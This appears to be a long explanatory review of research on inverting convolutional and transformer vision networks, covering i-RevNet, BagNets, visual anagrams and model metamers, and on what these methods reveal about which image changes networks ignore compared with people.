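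Pooling can preserve nearly all the information in its input. Bruna and colleagues considered a layer that takes random weighted sums of its inputs, sorts them into groups and outputs the largest absolute value in each group. If there are at least four groups per input number, the outputs almost surely determine the input, except for its overall sign. This holds for any group size, though group size affects how stable the inverse is. AlexNet has far less redundancy, since its first pooling layer outputs fewer than half as many values as the image contains.

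Stability matters for the odd reconstructions because a layer can be invertible and still barely respond to some large changes in its input. For example, the outputs of two units that compute *a* + *b* and *a* + 1.01*b* determine *a* and *b* exactly. The input (20, 10) gives 30 and 30.1, and (30, 0) gives 30 and 30. The inputs differ a lot, but the error between their outputs is about 0.000006 on Mahendran and Vedaldi's scale, which would count as an excellent match in a search. Behrmann and colleagues measured how strongly a small convolutional network stretches or shrinks changes in different directions. Over the first five layers, the strongest stretching increased and the weakest responses became weaker.

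### A classifier that discards nothing until the end

Deep networks might need to lose information to classify well. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, tested this by building a convolutional network that can be run backwards from its last convolutional layer to the image. Each block splits its activations into two halves, *u* and *v*. It passes *v* on unchanged and replaces *u* with *u* + *f*(*v*), where *f* is an ordinary stack of convolutions and ReLUs. If *u* = 5, *v* = 3 and *f*(3) = 2, the block outputs 3 and 7. To undo it, we compute *f*(3) again and subtract it from 7, which gives 5. We never have to invert *f*, so it can discard any amount of information. Instead of pooling, the network rearranges neighbouring values into separate maps, which makes the maps smaller without losing any values.

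They trained two versions on ImageNet. The first has more values in its layers than the image has, and it made 24.7% errors, the same as an ordinary ResNet, though it needed 181 million parameters against the ResNet's 26 million. The second keeps the number of values constant at 150,528 and has 29 million parameters. It made 26.7% errors, compared with 25.2% for a similar network that is not fully invertible. Running the second version backwards restored the validation photographs with a relative error of about three in a million. So a network can classify about as well as its ordinary counterparts without discarding anything before the last step, in which i-RevNet averages over positions, applies a ReLU and computes the 1,000 logits. (In a successor, the fully invertible RevNet, Jacobsen and colleagues removed that step as well.)

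In the second version, no odd image can exactly match a photograph just before the last step, because every set of activations belongs to a single image. An approximate match may still be possible. For a typical photograph, Jacobsen and colleagues measured how much the activations respond to small changes in each of 150,528 independent directions. The 1,000 most sensitive directions accounted for 80% of the total squared response, and the first 10,000 for 97%. On average, a change in one of the remaining 140,000 or so directions moves the activations only about a sixtieth as far as an equal change in one of the top 1,000. A search that stops at an error of 10% could therefore probably return a strange image from i-RevNet too, even though the network keeps all the information about the photograph.

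An odd-looking inversion with a small error doesn't prove that a layer has discarded anything. For AlexNet, the dimension count does prove that something is discarded, but it doesn't show whether the layer responds to the scrambling of the fox very weakly or not at all.

In i-RevNet, as in an ordinary ResNet, photographs of different classes become easier to separate with depth. Jacobsen and colleagues took the activations at each depth, averaged them over positions and gave them to two simple classifiers, one of which copies the label of the most similar training image. Both became more accurate from layer to layer. At the final layer, they could keep only the few hundred combinations of averaged activations that vary most between photographs without noticeably reducing accuracy on 100 classes.

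## What have the deep layers learned to ignore?

Inverting the same representation several times, starting from different noise each time, can show which changes a layer ignores. The resulting images all produce nearly the same activations, so the layer responds weakly or not at all to the differences between them.

### Four reconstructions of one source

Mahendran and Vedaldi did this with VGG-VD-16 and three pictures: a spoonbill (a wading bird), a monkey and a piece of abstract art. They made four reconstructions of each picture from two convolutional layers, conv4_1 and conv5_2, and from the fully connected layer fc7. Reconstructions from deeper layers deform the subject more. The conv5_2 reconstructions show the spoonbill in slightly different poses, most visibly in the position of its legs. Those from fc7 contain several copies of the bird or its parts, in different places and at different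 sizes, and the monkey repeats in the same way.

The abstract picture is a useful comparison because it has no object to recognise. Its overall texture is similar in every reconstruction, but the corners fall in different places, the edges differ in number and direction, and patches at the same spot have different colours. The representation preserves texture and loses layout here even though the ImageNet training photographs contain no such pattern, which Mahendran and Vedaldi take as a sign that the representation is fairly generic.

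Sizes change too. In the fc7 reconstructions, the monkey's eye is about 20% larger than in the source, and the patches of the abstract picture are about 70% larger. A layer that ignored size would allow smaller copies as well as larger ones, so ignoring size does not by itself explain this consistent enlargement. Mahendran and Vedaldi found the enlargement typical of VGG-VD-16 and suggest that this network is better at representing fine detail, such as texture, which is most visible in large objects.

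They concluded that the deepest layers treat the original picture and a collection of scrambled parts as equivalent, but they based this on three pictures judged by eye. The search was also less strict at some layers than at others. The constant *C*, which sets the weight of matching relative to smoothness, was 300 for conv4_1, 20 for conv5_2 and 1 for fc7, so some of the extra variety at fc7 may come from a looser match.

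### Are local parts enough for the label?

A beak and some pink feathers might identify a spoonbill wherever they appear in the picture. If so, training a network only to name the bird does little to make it record how the parts fit together. Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested this idea on VGG-16 (the more common name for VGG-VD-16) in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*.

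They needed images with the same local features as a photograph in a different arrangement. Shuffling square tiles would create new features along the seams, so they used texture synthesis instead. It starts from noise, like an inversion, but matches a summary of the activations that leaves out location. For each pair of filters in a layer, the method multiplies their activations at every position and adds up the products. If one filter gives 2, 0 and 1 at three positions and another gives 1, 0 and 3, the total is 2 + 0 + 3 = 5. Moving the first pair of values to the end gives 0 + 3 + 2, which is also 5. The totals record which features occur together and how strongly, but not where.

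VGG-16 scored 90.1% on the original photographs and 79.4% on the texturised versions. Brendel and Bethge report that people find the task much harder once overall shapes are gone, but they give no figure. The result fits the fc7 reconstructions well. However, the texture method works by matching activations inside a VGG network, so the images may suit VGG-16 better than another classifier. The method is also known to fail with ResNets and DenseNets, two later families of convolutional networks.

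The other test measured how well a network can classify photographs from local features alone. Brendel and Bethge modified a ResNet-50 so that each of its final activations depends on only a small patch of the image. This network, a BagNet, computes class scores for each patch separately and averages them, so it cannot relate distant parts of the image to each other. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the correct class was among its five highest scores for 80.5% of photographs, about as often as for AlexNet. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, this rose to 87.6%.

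Some of the local clues have little to do with the object. BagNets often recognise a tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. A picture of five separate wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a picture of a real bicycle, which has only two.

A BagNet's accuracy shows that local features are enough to label most ImageNet images, but not that ordinary networks rely on them, so Brendel and Bethge also tested whether they do. They covered spaced-out patches, about a quarter of the image in total, with the patches' average colour. If each patch contributes to the class score independently, covering them all at once should lower the score by the sum of the drops from covering each one alone. This was roughly true of VGG-16 for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. It was less true of deeper and more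 accurate networks, so in those networks the effect of one part depends more on the rest of the image.

The networks also rely on similar places in the image. When Brendel and Bethge covered the 100 small squares that mattered most to a BagNet, out of 784 in each image, VGG-16's probability for its leading class fell to an average of 0.15. Four methods that pick squares by examining VGG-16 itself lowered it slightly less, to 0.16 at best. Covering the BagNet's squares lowered the probability only to 0.37 in the much deeper ResNet-152. VGG-16 therefore comes fairly close to classifying by a collection of parts, and closer than the later networks do.

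### Do newer networks use the arrangement?

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) built pairs of pictures by arranging the same sixteen square pieces in two different orders. One order shows, for example, a wolf, and the other an elephant.

A diffusion model, which works by removing noise in small steps, produced both pictures together. At each step it estimated the noise twice, once with the pieces in the wolf's order and once in the elephant's. The program moved the second estimate back into the wolf's order, added it to the first and used the sum to update the shared image. The result had to look like a wolf and, after rearrangement, like an elephant.

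There are 72 such pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both pictures correctly. Random guessing would succeed once in 81 tries, or about 1.2% of the time. A network that took no account of arrangement would give both pictures the same label and could never succeed. These are some of the scores, out of 86 networks:

| Network | Type | Pairs named correctly |
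|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | local patches only | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional, trained on labels | 16.67% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer, trained on labels | 23.61% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | transformer, trained without labels | 61.11% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | transformer, trained with text | 77.78% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | transformer, trained with text | 77.78% |

The best networks scored nearly as well as people who saw each picture for three quarters of a second, so newer networks don't all ignore arrangement. The transformer design alone cannot explain the improvement. ViT-B/16 and SigLIP's image network share that design and have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.35% and 74.96%), but ViT-B/16 named 17 pairs correctly and SigLIP's network named 56. Their training differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the training matters. Training on photographs with altered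 textures, a common way to make networks rely more on shape, had almost no effect on the score.

A low score could also result from the style of the pictures. They imitate paintings with a simple black texture on a grey background, and a network trained on photographs might fail to recognise them even if it registers arrangement well. Comparing activations inside the networks is therefore more informative. Doshi and colleagues measured how similar the activations were for two pictures made of the same pieces and for two pictures of the same animal made of different pieces. In ResNet-50, the pictures with shared pieces had more similar activations at every layer, including the last. In EVA-CLIP, shared pieces mattered most in the early layers, but by the last layers only the animal mattered.

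Doshi and colleagues also located the stage at which DINOv2 begins to use arrangement. DINOv2 divides the image into patches 14 pixels wide, and each layer updates every patch using information from the others. Limiting each patch in one of the middle layers to information from neighbours at most one or two patches away greatly reduced the score. Allowing information only from patches farther away had little effect. The same restrictions had less effect in the ordinary ViT-B/16.

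The scrambling that Mahendran and Vedaldi saw is thus probably still typical of networks trained only to assign ImageNet labels, such as ResNet-50, but it is a poor guide to networks like SigLIP and DINOv2. However, Doshi and colleagues did not invert any of the networks, and a layer that distinguishes a wolf from an elephant might still fail to distinguish a wolf from a jumble of wolf parts.

### Searching for the largest ignored changes

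Inversion looks for an image that matches a layer's activations, but it doesn't control how that image differs from the source. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched directly for large differences. Their method keeps the activation of a single output unit, such as the one for "cup", close to its value for a reference image, while pushing the activations at an earlier layer, or the pixels themselves, as far as possible from those of the reference.

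The search doesn't need gradients, so it works even when the experimenter can't see inside the network. A fixed generator turns lists of 4,096 numbers into images. In each of up to 500 rounds, the program tries 50 lists, ranks the resulting images on both aims, and uses the best 30% to choose the next lists.

Tausani and colleagues applied this to 77 output units of ResNet-50, with ten runs per unit. The kind of change depended on the stage at which they forced the difference:

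- at the pixels, mostly brightness and contrast
- in a middle layer, mostly texture and colour
- in a late convolutional layer, often a new viewpoint or several copies of the object

The last group resembles the repeated birds from VGG-VD-16's fc7, but it came from a different method and network, and the two results mean different things. An inversion from fc7 holds all of that layer's activations nearly constant, so repetition in the picture must have little effect on them. The ResNet-50 search instead required the late layer's activations to change, and only the output unit was insensitive to the changes in the image. When the references were photographs, the new images' late-layer activations were an average distance of 858 from the reference's, more than twice the 385 for other photographs of the same class.

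Keeping one output unit active is also much easier than matching a whole layer, because the other 999 class scores can change freely. The generator was trained on natural pictures, which helps explain why its images look so much like objects. Tausani and colleagues note that these images lack the fine, noise-like patterns usually found in images that strongly activate an ordinary network.

Other networks and people could often name the objects in the images. Choosing from twelve categories, six other ordinary networks averaged about 78% correct on ResNet-50's late-layer images but only 40% on its pixel-level ones. The 25 human participants, who saw each image for a twentieth of a second, also did best with the late-layer images. Forcing a difference in the pixels therefore tends to uncover changes that only the ordinary network being tested ignores, whereas forcing one in a late layer more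 often yields another recognisable view of the object. When the ResNet-50 had adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, people found the late-layer images hardest.

Transformers showed less variety. In two versions of ViT-B/16, one trained with text, changes forced in the middle and late layers looked very similar.

The search also gives a rough idea of how varied the ignored changes are when images must look fairly natural. Tausani and colleagues collected 500 images for each of the three stages, using the chickadee output unit in the adversarially trained ResNet-50. By one estimate, each set varied along only about 10 to 30 independent dimensions. Pixel space has more than a hundred thousand free directions, but changes along most of them would presumably look like faint noise, which the generator rarely produces.

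### What training adds

A network's design determines some of what its layers ignore. ResNet-50 averages its last maps over all positions before it computes the class scores, so rearranging the values within those maps cannot affect the label. A BagNet's design also prevents distant parts of the image from interacting. AlexNet and VGG-16 have neither restriction at fc6, where every position has its own weights, so a unit there could respond to a beak above a pair of legs but not to a beak below them.

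Inverting an untrained network can separate the effects of training from those of design. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) inverted VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, with entirely random weights and no natural image prior. They recovered a photograph of a monkey in fine detail from each of the sixteen convolutional layers and five pooling layers, and its rough contours from the first two fully connected layers. With trained weights, the same search rarely recovered even the contours from the fifth pooling layer.

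Surprisingly, the trained network gives worse reconstructions than the one with random weights. This suggests that the layers and pooling preserve the layout of a photograph fairly well, and that training makes the deep layers less sensitive to it. Random weights in the fully connected layers lose detail because there are far fewer activations than pixels, but they don't turn one monkey into several. The repeated parts therefore appear to come from training. This makes sense because ImageNet photographs show beaks in many places and at many sizes, so weights that respond to a beak anywhere help to reduce errors.

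The comparison has weaknesses, though. In their main tests, He and colleagues drew several random sets of weights for each layer and kept the set that allowed the best reconstruction of a single reference image, which is a mild form of training for invertibility. Weights drawn without this selection also gave closer reconstructions than the trained ones, so the selection cannot explain the whole difference. Both networks also used average pooling, which takes account of every value in a window, instead of max pooling. VGG-16 and AlexNet use max pooling, so they probably lose more information at these steps.

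A failed search doesn't prove that the information is gone. With random weights, the search by He and colleagues gave good results from one of the last convolutional layers within 100 rounds. With trained weights, its results were still worse after 2,000 rounds, and another 2,000 made no difference. The search may have got stuck. Mahendran and Vedaldi, who did use a natural image prior, recovered the nose and eyes of a fox from the last convolutional layers of the trained VGG-VD-16. So the trained layers held more of the picture than He and colleagues' search could extract.

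He and colleagues also produced convincing textures with random weights, nearly indistinguishable from those of the trained network. Texture synthesis thus works largely because of the network's structure and because the summary leaves out location. Producing a good texture from a network's activations is therefore no evidence that the network has learned to prefer texture. Evidence of that preference has to come from classification results, such as VGG-16's 79.4% accuracy on texturised images.

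### Information that is present but unused

A layer can contain information that the network does not use for the label. *Readout Representation* measures what a layer contains by reconstructing the source from noisy activations. The measure, called "representation size", is the largest amount of damage to the activations at which the reconstruction still correlates with the source at better than 0.9. Damage is 0 when the noisy activations correlate perfectly with the original ones and 1 when there is no correlation.

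A large representation size is a sign of redundancy, because it means that many sets of activations lead back to nearly the same image. The usual case in inversion is the opposite, with repeated reconstructions showing that many images lead to nearly the same activations.

In VGG19, the average size was 0.81 at the first convolutional layer and 0.73 at conv3_1, then fell to 0.40 at conv4_1 and 0.11 at conv5_1. The method's untrained generator favours smooth, natural-looking images, so it can remove some noise by itself. Applied directly to noisy pixels, without VGG19, it gave a size of 0.32. The middle layers therefore add considerable redundancy, while conv5_1 tolerates less damage than the raw picture. The results at conv4_1 and conv5_1 also varied widely between images. Lower and middle layers of DINOv2 and lower layers of CLIP, another transformer, also tolerated heavy damage.

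Representation size also seems related to whether the network gets the label right. In a small comparison of eight correctly and eight wrongly classified images, the correctly classified ones had larger sizes, especially in the later layers. For images of pure noise, the size was zero at every layer, probably in part because the generator is bad at producing noise.

None of this shows which information the network uses to classify an image. VGG19's middle layers preserve the exact position of a bird's legs, but the class score may hardly depend on it. The experiment did not include the fully connected layers, where the oddest inversions come from, so it doesn't show how much of the layout they retain. *Readout Representation* argues that a group of units can support abstract categories and fine detail at once, which suggests a different account of the deep layers.

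On this account, a layer can classify a bird in any pose without discarding the pose. It can keep identity and pose in separate directions, meaning different combinations of its activations. Suppose one unit computes identity plus pose and another computes identity minus pose. For a bird with identity 5 and pose 2, the units give 7 and 3. If the pose changes to −1, they give 4 and 6. Both activations change, so neither unit is invariant to pose, but a class score that adds them is 10 each time. A later layer could subtract them to get twice the pose.

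The late-layer images from Tausani and colleagues fit this account. The late layer responded strongly to new viewpoints and extra copies of the object, while the output unit stayed active. In 94% of the runs for the ordinary ResNet-50, most of the search's final images activated the unit at least as strongly as any ImageNet training photograph did. Something between the late layer and the output must therefore cancel most of the change, as the addition does in the example.

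The fc7 layer could store pose in a direction separate from identity even though its reconstructions don't reproduce the pose, because that direction may account for only a small part of the activations. Suppose the part that represents identity has length 10 and the part at right angles to it that represents pose has length 2. Reversing the pose completely then moves the activations by a distance of 4. On the squared scale that Mahendran and Vedaldi use, the error is 4² / (10² + 2²), or about 0.15, which is within the 10 to 20% they report for AlexNet. A search could therefore get the pose entirely wrong and still appear to have matched the layer.

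A more direct test would be to change only the pose in a photograph and measure how the activations change, or to train a simple classifier to read the pose from them. If the classifier succeeded at fc7, that layer would still contain information about pose, and the scrambled reconstructions would show only that pose has little effect on its activations.

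## Do people ignore the same differences?

A layer that responds only weakly to pose may resemble human vision, since people can name a spoonbill in any pose. But a network could also ignore changes that matter a great deal to people. Feather and colleagues tested for this with model metamers, which people should still recognise if a network ignores only what people ignore. People recognised metamers from the networks' early stages, but most of those from the latest stages looked like noise.

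The word "metamer" comes from the study of colour. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical, because the eye has only three types of colour sensor and both lights affect all three in the same way. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a classic case of learning how vision works from stimuli that people cannot tell apart. A model metamer applies the same idea to a network's activations.

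### The logic of the test

Let *M* be the layer pre-image of a source photograph. Let *H* be the set of images that people would put in the same category as the photograph. If the network has the same invariances as people, then at every layer

*M* ⊂ *H*.

A single metamer that people can't recognise is enough to violate this condition. Pre-images grow or stay the same with depth, so a network may meet the condition in its early layers and violate it in later ones. The test can therefore show roughly where the condition first fails.

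Passing the test proves little. A program that just copies its input can't recognise anything, yet it passes perfectly, as Feather and colleagues point out, because each photograph's only metamer is the photograph itself. The invertible i-RevNet would also pass at any layer before its last step, if the search found exact matches.

A failure is more informative. It shows that the representation isn't enough by itself to explain how people recognise things, but it doesn't show that the brain lacks that representation. For example, human hearing uses sound statistics averaged over time, even though people can't recognise speech metamers that match only those averages.

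In the classic experiments on colour, people judged whether two stimuli looked the same. Feather and colleagues considered that test too strict, so they asked people to name the metamers instead. People can tell two pictures of a spoonbill apart by any detail they notice, including details that don't help them name the bird. A network trained only to name objects might ignore those details and still name objects just as people do. A metamer that fails the more lenient test would also fail the strict one, because people who can't recognise it at all could certainly tell it from the original photograph.

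### The experiments

Feather, Durango and colleagues ran the first version of the test on image and speech networks in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019). People recognised metamers from early layers but not from deep ones. The 2023 study covered many more networks and set explicit standards for how well a metamer had to match.

Each search began with a grey image containing faint random noise. It ran for 24,000 steps, compared with the 300 rounds that Mahendran and Vedaldi used, and halved the maximum step size every 3,000 steps. Feather and colleagues left out the penalties for extreme or jagged pixels because favouring natural-looking pictures could make a metamer recognisable when matching the activations alone would not.

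They also computed gradients as if the ReLU at the matched layer, and only that one, were absent. Otherwise, units with an output of zero would have had a gradient of zero and could not have guided the search.

Each metamer then had to pass two checks. Its activations had to match the source's more closely than those of a million random pairs of training images matched each other, on two kinds of correlation and on the ratio of signal to error. Its label only had to fall in the same one of 16 categories as the source's. The matches were generally good, with correlations close to 1, and the small differences in quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise.

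The sources were 400 photographs, 25 for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bicycle and clock. Online participants saw a picture for 300 milliseconds, then a patch of noise for another 300, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or a metamer, so nobody could name a metamer by remembering its source. The experimenters also mixed in 16 very easy trials that showed the icons themselves, and discarded the data of anyone who missed more than one.

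Guessing would give the right answer one time in 16, or about 6%. People in an earlier laboratory version got about 89% of the original photographs right, and the online participants did at least as well. The brief display therefore can't explain much of the failure on metamers.

This test covered ten standard networks, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger collections. For all ten, people did worse on metamers from later stages, and were close to chance at the latest stages. The networks recognised the metamers about as well as the photographs, as the method requires. People's mistakes on the late-stage images had no reliable pattern, so most of these images apparently didn't look like anything in particular. If metamers of dogs had tended to look like bears, for example, people would have repeatedly answered "bear".

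People could name the early-stage metamers, even though a program had made those from noise too. Starting from noise therefore doesn't by itself explain why people failed to recognise the late-stage ones.

Several of these networks were among the best available models of the primate visual system. At the time of the experiments, the first five ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on a benchmark of how well a network's activations predict recorded brain responses. Across 26 networks, benchmark scores did not correlate significantly with how recognisable the metamers were. A network can therefore predict brain responses to ordinary pictures rather well and still respond in the same way to a picture of a dog and a patch of noise.

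The result was similar for sound. Feather and colleagues used two word-recognition networks to make metamers of two-second speech clips. Listeners had to choose from a list of 793 words the one spoken in the middle of each clip. They did much worse with metamers from late stages, which sounded like noise. The problem is therefore unlikely to be limited to images.

### Explanations that did not work

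Most of these networks had learned from labelled photographs, whereas people learn to see mostly without labels. Feather and colleagues therefore tested four networks with self-supervised training, which uses no labels and instead rewards a network for producing similar activations for different versions of one photograph, such as two crops of it. Some of these networks had more recognisable metamers at the intermediate stages, but people were again close to chance at recognising those from the final stages. So labels are not the cause, or at least not the only one. Self-supervised training teaches networks to ignore cropping and similar changes, but evidently does not stop them from ignoring much else.

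Reliance on texture seems a more promising explanation, since VGG-16 did so well on texturised photographs. However, when a ResNet50 and an AlexNet were trained on photographs with altered textures, people found their metamers just as hard to recognise as those of the ordinary versions. Such training also barely helped with Doshi and colleagues' visual anagrams, so it may change less inside a network than its effect on classification suggests.

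More training data did not solve the problem either. Networks trained on very large image collections cope better with unusual pictures, such as line drawings and silhouettes. But scores on two common benchmarks of this ability had slightly negative correlations with metamer recognition (−0.16 and −0.17), and neither was significant.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training made a clear difference. At each step, a program searches for a small change to a photograph that pushes the network towards a wrong label, and the network then trains on the changed photograph with the right label.

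An adversarial example is an image that looks the same to people as a photograph but gets a different label from the network. Training against such images teaches the network to ignore more of what people ignore. The metamer test concerns the opposite problem, where the network ignores things that people notice. It was not obvious beforehand that the training would help with metamers, because a network could improve on one problem and not the other. For example, a program that labels every image "dog" would never change its label because of a small alteration, but every image would be a metamer for it.

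Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained vision networks, and people recognised the metamers of all five significantly better than those of the ordinary versions. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect, so the benefit depends on the changes being misleading. Making the search prefer smooth images, as Mahendran and Vedaldi did, also made an ordinary AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, but by less.

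People still found the late-stage metamers harder to recognize than real photographs, for every version of the training. The scores may also overstate how closely the networks match human perception, because with only 16 options, people can beat chance on a severely distorted image. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, which reviewed this work in 2025, concludes that adversarial training helped most but that no method closed the gap.

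The speech networks first convert a sound into a cochleagram, a map of its energy at each frequency over time, modelled on the inner ear. Training them with misleading changes to the cochleagram produced more recognisable metamers than training them with misleading changes to the original sound.

The results from Tausani and colleagues are less encouraging for adversarial training. They searched for large changes that a network ignores, and people recognised the resulting images better when the network was an adversarially trained ResNet50 than when it was an ordinary one. But this advantage shrank when the search forced the change at a deeper layer. When images were instead made only to activate a class unit as strongly as possible, people recognised those from the adversarially trained network about as well as natural photographs. Someone testing only those images could have concluded that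 the training had nearly solved the problem.

The two methods cover different changes that a network ignores. A metamer has to match every activation in a layer, while the search by Tausani and colleagues goes as far from the reference as a single unit allows. Adversarial training may therefore improve how a network treats images close to a photograph more than images farther from it. The type of adversarial training also matters. The shrinking advantage appeared in networks trained with a limit on the overall size of each change. When the limit applied to each pixel separately, deeper changes gave images that similarly trained networks recognised equally well or better. Tausani and colleagues do not report testing those images on people.

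### Is it robustness that helps?

If adversarial training helps by making networks robust, meaning hard to mislead with small changes to an image, then more robust networks should have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between robustness and people's recognition of final-stage metamers was 0.73, but most of this arose because networks with adversarial training scored high on both measures while the others scored low on both.

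Feather and colleagues then looked at 25 adversarially trained networks, which differed a lot in robustness and in how recognisable their metamers were. The correlation between the two was only 0.31 and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.099). With 25 networks, this cannot rule out a moderate relationship, but robustness clearly isn't a good guide to which of these networks will have recognisable metamers. Some other aspect of the training, not yet identified, seems to explain the differences in recognisability.

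Two modified versions of AlexNet support the same conclusion. One starts with fixed filters and added noise to imitate the first visual area of the primate brain. The other, LowpassAlexNet, reduces aliasing, which occurs when a layer keeps only some of its values and fine patterns are confused with coarse ones. The two were about equally robust, and both were more robust than the original, but people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much better than the other model's.

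Aliasing can create an invariance. Suppose a layer receives the values 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which might come from fine stripes, and keeps every second one. It passes on 1, 1, 1, as it would for a uniform bright area. Every later layer then responds identically to the two patterns, though people can easily tell them apart. If the layer first averages each value with its neighbour, the stripes become 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and the bright area remains 1, 1, 1. The stripes now match a uniform grey, which is how fine stripes look to people from far enough away.

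This kind of averaging helped a great deal at LowpassAlexNet's intermediate stages but hardly at all at its final ones. In the earlier experiments on speech networks, reducing aliasing also made metamers easier to recognise, except those from the deepest layers. Aliasing therefore explains part of the gap, but something else contributes at the final stages.

### Other networks fail too

Feather and colleagues tested whether the networks shared a set of invariances that people lack, perhaps because they all trained on similar photographs, by showing each network's metamers to the others. Other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of an ordinary ResNet50 or of networks with self-supervised training. They were much better at recognising metamers from adversarially trained networks and from LowpassAlexNet's intermediate stages.

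The other networks also tended to fail on the same metamers as people. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, how well people recognised the metamers correlated strongly with how well other networks did. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of the invariances are peculiar to one network. In the McGovern Institute's *Deep neural networks don't see the world the way we do* (2023), their co-author Josh McDermott explains that each model has become invariant to particular changes to which other models are not invariant.

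This is a little surprising, because networks that classify photographs well must agree about most photographs. A toy case shows how they can still disagree about other images. Suppose two numbers, *a* and *b*, describe each image, the right label depends only on *a*, and *b* is always zero in photographs. One network computes *a* + *b* and another computes *a* − *b*. Both give 4 for the photograph (4, 0), and they agree on every other photograph too.

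The image (1, 3) is a metamer of that photograph for the first network, since 1 + 3 = 4. The second network gives −2 for it, and a person who goes by *a* sees a 1, so both fail to recognise it for the same reason. Real networks have millions of weights that the training photographs do not fully determine. Feather and colleagues note that training picks out one of many functions that fit the data.

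The toy case also suggests why adversarial training could help. Small changes to *b* alter the first network's output but not the right label, so the training would push the weight on *b* towards zero. A network that computes *a* alone has metamers such as (4, 3) and (4, −7), which look odd but still have the right *a*. This explanation must be incomplete, though, because the most robust networks don't reliably have the most recognisable metamers.

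Networks and people often agree on images that look natural. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether a generated scene was the same as an original. People answered "same" more often when the two scenes produced more similar activations in an AlexNet trained on blurred images, at least when the generated scene drew on the places where that viewer had looked. This agreement is compatible with the failure on metamers, just as the two toy networks agree whenever *b* is zero.

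### Matching several networks at once

If reconstructions look odd because each network has its own idiosyncratic invariances, then an image that matches a photograph in several networks at once should be easier to recognise. In the toy case, the only image with *a* + *b* = 4 and *a* − *b* = 4 is the photograph (4, 0) itself. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried this with real networks in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their search rotates through a group of networks, taking ten steps towards a match in one before moving to the next. One group combined ConvNeXt, AlexNet, ResNet50 and ResNet18, and others consisted of transformers or of adversarially trained networks.

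They made metamers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth and tested them on about 25 networks not used in the search. On average, these networks recognised 48% of the early metamers, 55% of the middle ones and 42% of the late ones. In most earlier experiments, according to Lukas and colleagues, other networks had recognised fewer than 20% of late-stage metamers. The comparison somewhat favours the new metamers, because the latest were made at 80% of the depth, before the final stage, where the earlier metamers did worst.

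The averages combine groups of networks with very different results. Late-stage metamers from the convolutional networks were recognisable whether or not the networks had been adversarially trained. Those from ordinary transformers looked unnatural and were not recognisable to other networks. Metamers from adversarially trained transformers looked remarkably natural, but other networks often mislabelled them, so a natural appearance is not enough for a metamer to transfer.

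Lukas and colleagues blame the transformer design, which relates distant parts of an image from the start. Their supplementary experiment complicates this explanation. They drew 100 random groups of two to ten networks of all types and matched only their middle stages. On average, other networks recognised 75% of these metamers. The two networks that raised the score most were adversarially trained transformers, versions of Swin and ViT, so transformers evidently can contribute to recognisable metamers when the group includes other kinds of network.

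Lukas and colleagues did not test their metamers on people. They call some of them human-like based on their appearance, automatic measures of image quality, and recognition by other networks. Recognition by other networks is reasonable evidence, given how closely people and other networks agreed in the 2023 experiments. But those experiments used metamers of single networks, and the agreement might be weaker for images that already satisfy four networks.

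Ensemble metamers also leave the networks unchanged. An image that matches in four networks is a metamer of each of them, so AlexNet's pre-image contains recognisable pictures as well as noise, and AlexNet still labels the noise a dog. But the method does show that much of the noise depends on which network the search used, as the idea of idiosyncratic invariances predicts.

Human experiments have not yet covered the newer networks. The 2023 study in which people judged metamers did not include DINOv2 or SigLIP, which did so well on the visual anagrams. Tausani and colleagues tested a transformer, but only with other networks as judges, and they suggest larger models such as DINO for future work. DINOv2 and SigLIP would be interesting to test because they are sensitive to arrangement, unlike the older networks. That sensitivity may not be enough, since LowpassAlexNet and the self-supervised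 networks also improved at the intermediate stages but still failed at the end.

Feather and colleagues suggest a deeper reason for the gap. Human vision may keep pose and lighting rather than discard them, but in separate directions from an object's identity, as in the earlier example of the bird. Training a network on several tasks at once might encourage this, since a network that must report an object's pose as well as its name cannot ignore the pose. Generative training, in which a network learns how likely an image is given its content, might also encourage it. Some evidence from small tasks suggests that generative training helps, but in 2023 no such network could recognise objects as well as people do.

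### Might each person have idiosyncratic invariances too?

If networks can't recognise each other's metamers, perhaps people couldn't recognise each other's either. An image made to match a photograph in one person's brain might look like noise to everyone else. The 2023 results would then reflect something common to all recognition systems rather than a difference between networks and people. Nobody can currently test this directly, because finding such an image requires access to all of the system's activations and connections.

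Feather and colleagues raise this objection and reply that adversarial training and reduced aliasing removed a good part of the idiosyncratic invariances, so a recognition system need not have so many. That is a fair answer to the claim that such invariances are unavoidable, but it doesn't show that people have few, since human vision might have developed without whatever adversarial training provides. No network has yet eliminated them completely, so there is still no known example of a recognition system without any.

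Kamao and colleagues have taken a step towards measuring human metamers directly. Their method, first posted in 2025 and published in a journal in August 2026, gradually changes a photograph until a person notices. A network supplies only the directions of change, and the person's answers determine how far to go.

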